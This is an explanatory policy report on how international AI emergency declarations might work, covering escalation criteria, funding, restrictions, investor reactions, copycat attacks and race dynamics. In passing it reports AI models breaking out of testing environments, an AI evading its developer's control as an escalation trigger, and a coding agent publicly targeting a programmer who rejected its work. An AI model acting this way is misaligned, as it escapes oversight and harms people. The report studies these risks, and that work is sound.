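*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. It narrows 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI rules and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, to eight. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the scope of the rules. Certain events then go straight to the top level. For the rest, the assessor looks for related incidents, rates the type and severity of the harm, and asks whether it could cross borders or be irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses that suggest a worse incident could follow.

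Each incident falls into one of three categories. "Escalate" means countries should mobilize together, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China use Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
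| Thousands of people use the chatbot Grok to make sexualized fake images, some of them of minors | Escalate |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A network of over 280 websites plants pro-Kremlin disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| The platform Moltbook exposes 1.5 million access keys | Alert |
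| An AI coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |

Five of the ten incidents reached the top level, but that share may not hold for AI incidents in general. The researchers chose these ten to test difficult cases, and two of those five involve overlapping Russian campaigns. The researchers also acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. But if an international body declared a public emergency over every incident of this kind, people would probably soon stop paying attention.

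The IHR were one of the models for the events that skip the other checks. Under the treaty, a state must notify WHO of even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar list for AI:

- a model gives someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that could do great harm without its safeguards
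- an AI system evades its developer's control

The purpose of an AI emergency declaration would be to act before anyone gets hurt. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. A company that discovers that its model weights have been stolen cannot confirm any of these, because the harm would happen later and somewhere else.

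Under the IHR, the Director-General still decides whether a notified case is an emergency. In the AI scheme, an event on the list goes directly to "escalate". Gomez and colleagues leave open which institution would then take charge.

Whether an event qualified for immediate escalation would depend on what counts as evading the developer's control. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Both events would qualify if breaking out of a test is enough, but an assessor could reasonably disagree if the developer could still shut the model down.

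### Harms that never stop

Gomez and colleagues found that rules designed for sudden events don't work for continuous harms, which either trigger an alert permanently or never trigger one. For example, OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, with no obvious starting date. That number would trigger a rule with a lower fixed threshold every week, but it would never trigger a rule that requires a distinct event.

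An alert triggered every week would have the same problem as the polio emergency. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for each harm and reporting only spikes, sustained increases or the crossing of a set limit. If the normal level were 500,000 users a week and the tolerance 20%, a company would have to report only when the figure passed 600,000.

The companies have the data, and without shared definitions, each developer in effect decides for itself what level is normal. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to report them. Governments that discover an outbreak face the same conflict of interest, but doctors abroad can detect a hidden outbreak when a sick traveler arrives. Outsiders may have no comparable way to discover that someone has copied a model's weights.

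### Who would give money, and for what?

Money for an Ebola epidemic pays for beds, laboratories and burial teams in countries that cannot afford them. The needs in an AI emergency would depend on the event. Governments would need engineers to repair systems and money to keep services running after a cyberattack on hospitals, for example, but it isn't clear what a donor could usefully buy after the theft of an AI model's weights.

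Governments and donors are already discussing funding for AI safety in poorer countries, but not emergency funding. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The Barbados summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. All of this would take years to build. Wilkinson and colleagues come closer to emergency finance by recommending that governments give national AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in crises.

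Rich countries would probably pay for their own response, as they mostly did with H1N1, so appeals for donations would mainly be for poorer countries. A declaration might help by showing donors that the need is real. But donors took about five months to pay the first billion dollars after each of the two large Ebola declarations. A cyberattack can do most of its damage in days, so donations that slow would mainly pay for repairs.

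An AI emergency declaration might help most by persuading AI companies to lend engineers or release a fix. A few companies employ the people who understand the most capable models, and only those companies can change or switch off the versions that run on their own servers. Their cooperation could help more than a large pledge of money, and would work faster.

Victims might also demand compensation from the developer, which they can't do with a virus. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in the country. The Paris Call, signed by policymakers, recognizes a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. If a declaration helped victims win such claims, the developer would have a strong reason to resist it.

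### Whom would governments restrict?

Travel bans would make little sense, because software can cross borders without a traveler. Governments would be more likely to block a model, bar a company from their market or cut off a country's access to chips and services. Mottley wants the terms of sale to let small states stop using a purchased model in an emergency. Macron argues that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain market access.

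The release of an AI model has already led governments to impose such restrictions without a declaration, as outbreaks have. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. By early February, Italy had blocked DeepSeek's app over data protection, and Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices.

A declaration could still speed up restrictions or spread them to more countries, because a government that fears looking idle can block a foreign model much more easily than it can repair a power grid. Blocking the model may also be popular if local companies compete with it. But hospitals and businesses that depend on the model would lose it, and they might have no good substitute.

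WHO's usual advice against barriers would not carry over to AI, because withdrawing a dangerous model could work well if it runs only on the developer's servers. The companies that signed the Paris Call have committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. Shutdowns would do little about stolen weights or about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An international body would therefore have to recommend restrictions in some emergencies and oppose them in others, which is harder to communicate than "keep borders open".

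Restrictions could also discourage reporting. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company that reports one could still lose customers or access to foreign markets. A company that expects a report to lead to a ban in 20 countries has a reason to classify an incident as minor.

### What would investors do?

Investors mostly ignored WHO's declarations, but they have reacted strongly to AI news. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell by about 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for a single day at the time. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could build good models cheaply. The next day the shares rose by about 9%.

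R1 had been public for several trading days before prices fell, so an event study centered on its release could have missed the reaction. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart just before the fall, which may have made investors realize that everyone else was paying attention too. This fits the idea that prices can react to common knowledge as well as to news.

The fall also affected only part of the market. Nvidia made up nearly 7% of the S&P 500, so its shares alone accounted for more than one percentage point of the index's 1.5% fall that day. AI news can ruin some companies' prospects and improve others', and an analyst who looked only at the index would have missed most of these differences.

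DeepSeek's release showed that AI news can move share prices, but it was a commercial surprise rather than an official warning, so it doesn't show that a declaration would move them. A declaration would probably matter to investors if it led them to expect restrictions on a large developer, because AI companies and their suppliers make up a large part of the American stock market. In January 2020, investors could draw reassurance from five earlier declarations, but they would have no such record for a first AI emergency.

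A company's shares could even rise when an international body calls its model dangerous. Suppose a declaration reveals that a model can break into most banks' systems. Investors see a 30% chance that governments will ban the model, which would cost its developer $100 billion, and a 70% chance that banks will pay to use it for defense, which would bring in $50 billion. The expected change is a gain of $5 billion (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100). These numbers are invented, and others could easily give an expected loss. Disease emergencies differ because an outbreak gives investors no reason to value the virus.

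Leaks would be a more serious problem for an AI body than they are for WHO. WHO consults the affected government before declaring an emergency, but an AI body would probably need to consult the developer, whose staff may own shares worth millions and could guess that a declaration was coming.

### Would the public panic?

People can become alarmed about AI without a declaration. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning and the announcements about models breaking out of tests intensified the debate over regulation. An official declaration would add to that debate, as WHO's declarations often add to existing ones, and its effect would be just as hard to isolate.

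The evidence from H1N1 suggests that lasting mass panic is unlikely, but a few people acting sensibly could do harm. If a declaration warned that AI-assisted hackers were attacking banks, customers might withdraw their savings because they expected others to do so. These withdrawals can make a bank fail even if the hackers never reach it, which is far more damaging than shoppers buying extra toilet paper.

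Practical advice would therefore matter as much as it does in an epidemic, but it might be harder to give. People can wash their hands during an influenza outbreak and update their software during some cyberattacks, but they can do very little about a stolen AI model. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that officials prepare in advance to explain an AI crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

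### A virus does not react to an announcement

WHO can usually say where an outbreak is and which state needs help, but this can be much harder with an AI emergency. In the Claude Code case, the hackers were linked to China, the company was American and the victims were in several countries. A declaration over such an attack would look like an accusation, even if it named nobody, and any of the governments involved might object. The IHR apply whether or not an outbreak was deliberate, which avoids part of this problem. Gomez and colleagues left the attacker's intent out of their criteria partly for the same reason.

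AI emergencies could also move faster and be harder to end. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware reached computers in about 150 countries within days. WHO took two days to follow the DRC's Ebola declaration in 2026, and even that might be too slow for such an attack. Nobody can recall stolen model weights once copies have spread, so a declaration over a theft might have no clear end point and could lose its meaning, as the polio emergency largely has.

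Unlike Ebola, dangerous AI capabilities are also valuable. A model that finds security flaws for criminals can find them for the people who fix them. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as competing for a technological advantage that neither wants to give up. A declaration could therefore show rivals that a capability is worth building, or lead countries to treat a shared danger as a race.

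Powerful states may dispute the warning. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported such a disagreement in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that President Trump brought together technology executives that month to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. Within the industry, executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. If the country where most leading developers are based rejected a declaration, other governments could still restrict those developers' models, but they would have little power to change how companies build them.

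The declaration itself would lead some developers to check their own models for the same weakness and fix it, which is the response an international body would want. Others might look less hard for incidents, because they would have to report any they found. Attackers would learn that defenders had noticed them, so they could switch to another model or strike before the fix was ready. People who had never considered such an attack might decide to copy it.

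## Could publicizing an AI-assisted attack inspire others to copy it?

Publicity about an AI-assisted attack could plausibly inspire copycats, but nobody seems to have traced a copycat attack to the misuse reports that AI companies publish. The best evidence that coverage matters comes from the Vienna subway, where suicides and attempts fell sharply after a campaign to change how newspapers reported them. Researchers disagree about whether mass killings inspire more killings within weeks. When someone publishes a software flaw, attackers tend to exploit it sooner, though not clearly more often in total. AI-assisted crime is probably most like the software case, because many attackers want money or information and will copy whatever works.

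### How one attack could lead to others

Copycat contagion is a rise in the chance of similar acts caused by publicity about an earlier one. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, treated American killings somewhat like an infection. Each one raises the chance of another for a while, and the effect then fades. In simplified form:

expected events today = baseline + n × fading influence of earlier events

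The baseline is the number of events that would happen without contagion, and n is the average number of further events that each one directly inspires. If n is 0.3, one attack leads to 0.3 more, those lead to another 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), and so on:

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

A hundred attacks that would have happened anyway therefore become about 143. The total rises steeply as n approaches 1. The hundred attacks become 200 when n is 0.5 and 1,000 when n is 0.9. The formula stops working when n is 1 or more, because each generation of copies is at least as large as the last.

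### Are mass killings contagious?

Towers and colleagues fitted this model to lists of American killings and shootings from the late 1990s to 2013. They defined a mass killing as a killing with at least four victims.

| Type of event | Number | Further events inspired by each (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) |
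| Shootings with at least three people shot but no more than three killed | 373 | 0.28 (0–0.62) |

For the first two types, inspired events came about 13 days after the original on average. In the model, half of them occur within nine days and a tenth occur after a month or more.

The third result was not statistically significant. Towers and colleagues suggest that smaller shootings may be less contagious because they are common and less sensational. But the estimate of 0.28 is almost the same as the one for mass killings, only less certain, so the study does not establish that less publicized shootings inspire fewer copies. The study tested whether events cluster in time, for whatever reason, and did not measure news coverage.

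Random events also cluster. The full list, including killings without firearms, has 232 mass killings in eight years, or one every 12.6 days on average. If they happened at random at that rate, each would be followed by another within 13 days about 64% of the time, and many of these would look like copies.

*Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, by Lankford and Tomek, tested whether mass killings inspire others to copy them. They compared the real clusters of killings with those in 500 simulations of 232 random dates each. They also compared killings that received different amounts of public attention. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they thought copying over longer periods was possible. *Random Acts of Violence?*, by King and Jacobson, examined 323 mass killings between January 2006 and October 2016. These were spread evenly over the period, and the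 time since the last one did not help predict the next.

Studies of media coverage have also had mixed results. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* found a significant link between online coverage of one shooting and the timing of the next, but considered only the most recent incident. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites a study which found that shootings increased coverage, but coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings.

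On balance, the evidence for contagion within a couple of weeks is weak. But a small effect would be hard to detect in a few hundred events, and these tests could easily miss someone who studies a famous killer for years before acting.

Comparing real dates with random ones can rule out chance, but not a shared cause. For example, school shootings are more common from September to April, so they would cluster even if no shooter had heard of another. Towers and colleagues adjusted for such patterns. A better design compares heavily covered events with similar ones that received little coverage, ideally because unrelated news took their place. Better still, researchers can study what happens when the coverage changes.

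### What happened when Vienna's newspapers changed their coverage

Suicides on the Vienna subway increased from 1984 to mid-1987, when sensational newspaper reports of them were common. In mid-1987, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and urged the press to limit or stop its reporting. There were 19 suicides and attempts in the first half of that year and 3 in the second, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of prevention research. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, another review, reports that the numbers stayed low afterwards. It also found some evidence that the change in reporting helped to reduce the national suicide rate, which suggests that people did not simply attempt suicide elsewhere.

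Part of the fall could be regression to the mean. Campaigners tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and a better half-year often follows an unusually bad one. Regression cannot easily explain a 75% reduction that lasted for five years. But researchers also found no significant link between clusters of suicides and press reports, which counts against the idea that individual stories lead to imitation. Data from one city also cannot rule out other causes.

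Other studies also suggest that publicity can lead to imitation. In Germany, suicidal acts on railways rose by 44% in the two months following a widely reported incident in December 2006, after adjusting for unemployment and temperature, according to *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide*. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* estimated that one measure of contagion among people already considering suicide tripled after a celebrity's death in 2014. This result is less direct because it comes from a model that assumes contagion exists and estimates its strength.

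The evidence for imitation is stronger for suicide than for mass killing, but it probably does not apply well to cyberattacks, because someone in despair who reads about a suicide is in a very different position from a criminal who reads about a profitable hack.

### Do copycats prefer what works?

Aircraft hijackers are a closer comparison, because many wanted a ransom or passage to another country. Hijackings were rare until 1968, surged until 1972 and then declined. In *The contagiousness of aircraft highjacking*, Holden (1986) fitted a contagion model to the surge and found that in the United States only successful hijackings inspired more. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied hijackings before 1986 using survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of the next attempt changes with circumstances. They also found that a run of hijackings led to more attempts only if they had succeeded.

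This makes sense if would-be hijackers were judging their chances. It also fits research by the criminologist Ray Surette, summarized in *When severe violence becomes a script*. Surette concluded that copycat crime is more common when the offender has a practical aim, such as theft, because the media can supply usable instructions. It is rarer in violence that expresses rage or despair, because few people have the motive. A minority of prisoners say they have tried a crime they had seen depicted, and they usually copied the technique.

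If AI-assisted attackers behave like hijackers, news that a company stopped an attack early should inspire fewer copycat attacks than news of a successful theft. An emergency declaration would be more likely to follow a successful attack than a failed one.

### How a warning can give attackers an idea

Attacks that need rare skills are harder to copy, but a warning can still make people want to try. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Pita and Gunaratna quote an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, to its military chief. A journalist later found the message on a computer bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often worrying in public about how easy they were to make.

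Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning may have come from William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

Other accounts differ from the one in the message. Former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda got the idea from an attack rather than from a warning about one. Both explanations could be partly true, and both involve publicity.

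Al-Qaeda had the idea of making an anthrax weapon but lacked the ability. Its program began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist it recruited could not obtain the necessary materials. A second recruit had to abandon the laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and also failed to make an effective anthrax weapon. Publicity may therefore lead many more people to want to carry out an attack than are able to, as long as the skills remain scarce.

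Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives a vocabulary for these risks. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds:

- a data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint
- an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details
- an attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public
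- a template hazard comes from an example that others may imitate, such as a bad role model

Zawahiri's message describes an attention hazard. Books and journals on biological weapons were already available, but attackers can do harm in many ways, and official alarm shows them which ones defenders fear most. An AI emergency declaration could do the same even if it contained no technical details.

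Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's paper catalogs possible harms but does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. Research on software flaws has come closer to doing that.

### Does publishing a software flaw help attackers?

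Someone who finds a security flaw can publish it immediately, which is known as full disclosure, or first tell only the people who can fix it. Publishing immediately warns users and pressures the software's maker, but also informs attackers.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that became public in these two ways. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company, also found that attacks were faster after immediate disclosure, but their total volume was slightly lower.

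These findings suggest that publicity affects when attackers use a flaw more than how much they use it. Timing still matters because an early attack can reach organizations that have not yet installed a fix. Full disclosure also had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Attackers may choose periods when defenders are overstretched, which would be a concern in an emergency.

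Attacks on some flaws that hackers had been exploiting in secret grew by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. This simple before-and-after comparison can make publicity look very harmful, but it mixes the effect of publicity with everything else that changes when a flaw becomes known. Comparing donations before and after a PHEIC has the same problem.

Attackers can learn about a flaw by studying what its fix changes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a fix reduced attacks at first. Attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, so secrecy does not prevent attacks by people who have already found a flaw.

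These studies are old, and attackers have become much faster. According to Mandiant estimates cited by DeepStrike, a security company, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack fell from 32 days in 2021–2022 to five days in 2023. The 2026 estimate is minus seven days, so the average attack now comes before the fix. If attackers already know about a flaw, they learn less from a public warning, and defenders benefit more from it.

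Individual flaws vary widely around this average, however. DeepStrike also cites figures for flaws first exploited in 2025. Attackers exploited about 29% of them on or before the day of publication and the other 71% only afterwards, so publicity could still have helped attackers in many of those later cases.

An AI developer can fix a weakness in a model on its own servers before announcing it. A declaration that reveals a weakness in an open-weight model could help attackers for much longer, because nobody can fix every downloaded copy.

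### What AI companies publish about misuse

Leading AI companies already publicize attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases, including scams, covert influence campaigns and cyber threats. Anthropic (2025) published case studies that August on subjects including an online store for stolen payment cards and a bot for romance scams.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage operation used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. In another, an app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks. The report describes who the attackers seem to have been, whom they targeted and which tasks they gave to AI. For some cases,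 it also lists web domains and other traces that defenders can look for.

Anthropic was much more cautious about biology. It left out the names of the research institutions and their countries, as well as the most sensitive details of the work. This makes sense because someone who copies work on a dangerous pathogen can do far more damage than a criminal who copies a dating scam. But Anthropic also says it selected the most notable and novel cases it had found. Their novelty makes them useful to defenders, and may also make them useful to potential copycats.

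The most suggestive evidence of copying comes from Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks. In November 2025, the company reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. Less than a year later, it reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) likewise reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents.

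Anthropic does not claim that its publicity caused the spread, and there are other good explanations. AI models improved greatly over those months, and anyone could download attack tools that automate many of the same steps. Legitimate programmers were using teams of agents too, so attackers could have had the idea themselves. Investigators may also have become better at finding such attacks.

AI developers are best placed to test for copying. They could search the accounts they ban for references to their own reports, or check whether attackers reproduce unusual details that first appeared in those reports. They could also compare techniques they publicized with similar ones they kept private. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so the data for a first attempt may already exist. Until someone runs such tests, the absence of any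 attack traced to publicity is only weak evidence that publicity is harmless.

Publicizing an attack can help defenders, though the benefits are hard to measure. Anthropic used its analysis of the banned accounts to improve its automatic detection of dangerous users. Other companies can look for the same patterns, and governments can learn about threats that only the developers see. In the dating-app case, the studio used models from several companies for different jobs, so no single developer could have seen the whole operation from its own data.

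But much of this benefit does not require publicity. Anthropic sent some details of the dating-app case directly to Apple, Google and other AI companies. Private sharing is less likely to inspire copies, though it does not reach small hospitals or businesses left off the list. Published traces may also be getting less useful, because attackers like the Russian group can replace their tools quickly. Bans do not always last either, and the operator of one platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude for sensitive biology was back within days.

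### Motive, target and method

Publicity can give a copycat a motive, a target or a method. Guidelines on reporting suicide make a similar distinction. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* sorts them into four groups, covering the method, the location, details that make readers identify with the person, and the prominence of the story. It cites interviews in which nearly all the survivors of one suicide method said they had learned of that method from the press.

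Publicity about the motive for an AI-assisted attack might show how much money the attackers made or how famous they became. This probably influences thieves less than it influences attackers who want attention, because many people already want to steal. Naming a type of target could matter more, because criminals learn where defenses are weak. But the people who run those systems need the same information. A warning that did not mention hospitals, for example, would do little to protect them.

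The details of a method help copycats most directly and the public least, and only the people who can fix the weakness need all of them. But AI may reduce how much detail an attacker needs. Al-Qaeda had an idea but could not carry it out. Anthropic believes AI has already closed much of the gap in skills and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If someone can give an AI agent a general idea and leave it to work out the rest, withholding the details offers less protection.

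An emergency declaration would reach many more people than a company's threat report, and a novice could hear of such attacks for the first time. Professional hackers follow their field and might learn little from it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, which suggests that experienced criminals do not need an announcement to give them the idea.

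Suppose, hypothetically, that each attack inspires an average of 0.2 others without a declaration and 0.3 with one. Counting copies of copies, a hundred initial attacks become 125 without the declaration and 143 with it. If the warning allows defenders to stop one in eight of the 143, about 125 succeed, the same number as without the declaration. If they stop more than that, the declaration has helped. This comparison counts all attacks as equally bad. For an attack that could kill millions, even a small increase in the number of capable people who try could outweigh the prevention of many ordinary thefts.

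## Could a declaration show rivals that a dangerous capability can be built?

A declaration could lead rivals to build a dangerous AI capability, but mainly if they had doubted it was possible. Leading developers seldom need an announcement to learn that a capability is possible, because they study each other's public models. In 2025 and 2026, makers of open-weight models usually matched the best public models within two to ten months. The risk is greater if the declaration concerns a model nobody outside the company has seen. An attacker can try a new trick for almost nothing, but a developer or government that wants to build the capability must decide whether to spend heavily on it.

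### How proof changes an investment

Suppose success would be worth $10 billion to a rival and trying costs $4 billion. If the rival gives success a 20% chance, its expected payoff is $2 billion, less than the cost, so it stays out. If an announcement raises its estimate to 70%, the expected payoff is $7 billion and it invests. The rival invests whenever it puts the chance above 40%, so the announcement changes its decision only if it moves the estimate past that point. A rival that already put the chance at 70% would have invested anyway, and one whose estimate rises from 5% to 30% still stays out.

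News that someone else has succeeded may also make the prize smaller. If coming second is worth only $5 billion, a 70% chance of it is worth $3.5 billion, and the rival stays out after all. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions earlier research in which firms reveal their progress to make cautious competitors give up. But firms often prefer secrecy. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) shows that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing a breakthrough.

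An announcement can also lower the cost of building a capability by revealing how someone did it. If the cost falls from $4 billion to $1.5 billion, even a rival that sees only a 20% chance of success will invest. An international body could leave the method out of a declaration, but hiding that the capability exists would be much harder.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet nuclear program is a useful test because Soviet leaders considered a bomb both before and after they learned of foreign efforts to build one. In February 1941, the physicist Victor Maslov urged the defense commissar to start a military program, although leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticized the idea. In its summary of *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), the Wilson Center calls the letter "one final attempt" to persuade the leadership.

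According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, the prevailing assumption was that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet spies reported that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to build one. The Kremlin became more interested in its own nuclear scientists and later put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of building a bomb. This fits the investment example well, though the invasion also made a powerful weapon more valuable to the Soviet Union.

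In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb.

Flerov had another reason to notice the silence, because American scientists had not responded to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, who called this lack of response "one of the foundations which convinced the Soviets" that the Americans were developing a bomb.

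Flerov could learn something from the missing articles only because physicists had published such work freely before they began to censor themselves. An international AI body could similarly reveal that it had found a dangerous capability if it regularly published assessments of every leading model and then withheld one.

It is hard to say how much Flerov's letter achieved. The army released him from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western program, and Stalin's government might have acted on their reports without him.

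The American government published the Smyth Report, its account of the atomic bomb project, on 12 August 1945. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, described in general terms how the project had separated uranium and made plutonium, but left out the design of the weapon. The destruction of Hiroshima six days earlier had already proved that a bomb was possible, but the report could still save other countries money by showing which approaches had worked.

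On 20 August, Stalin created a special committee to speed up the Soviet program, too soon after both events for the timing to separate their effects. Soviet spies had also supplied much more detail than the Smyth Report contained. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* claims that the Soviets got their last missing information by questioning the physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945. Others who have studied Bohr's answers think he revealed little that was not already in the Smyth Report. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Flerov witnessed it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

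### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's progress

The investment example is about whether a rival enters a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask how carefully developers behave once they are in one. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

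score = capability − safety

Being careful therefore slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

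Suppose that both teams know that one leads by 0.3, and that e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team would have to cut its own to 0.3 to draw level. Winning that way would be worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (a 60% chance of success, multiplied by 0.5), so the second team has no reason to compete harder. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by undercutting it. In general:

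leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

A team leading by only 0.1 would therefore choose a safety level of 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. Knowledge can raise the risk because teams that discover they are close cut their precautions to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, and the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak.

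The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for some example values.

| Teams, enmity and capability range | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row. In the last row it lowers the risk from 78% to 67%, because enmity is lower and skill matters less relative to cutting corners. The middle row is relevant to proof of possibility because, if a declaration persuades a third team to enter, the risk rises whatever the teams know about each other.

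Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but companies that test their own systems every day can't realistically remain completely ignorant. The model also assumes that every team already knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so it cannot show what happens when developers learn something about the danger from a declaration.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they discover they are close. In a summary, *Information in risky technology races*, they add that public knowledge can stop a state from starting a dangerous race because it wrongly believes it is behind.

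Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, but Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued even after American investigators learned this in late 1944. To stop such a project, correct information may need to arrive before a country has spent most of the money.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some laboratory evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants competed in pairs and could choose unsafe actions, which brought higher immediate payoffs and faster progress but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind drove them to take risks. A developer that learned from a declaration that it was far behind might react the same way, which would count against the prediction that distant rivals relax. But the participants risked only their own small payoffs,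 and company boards might be either more or less careful.

### How quickly AI developers catch up

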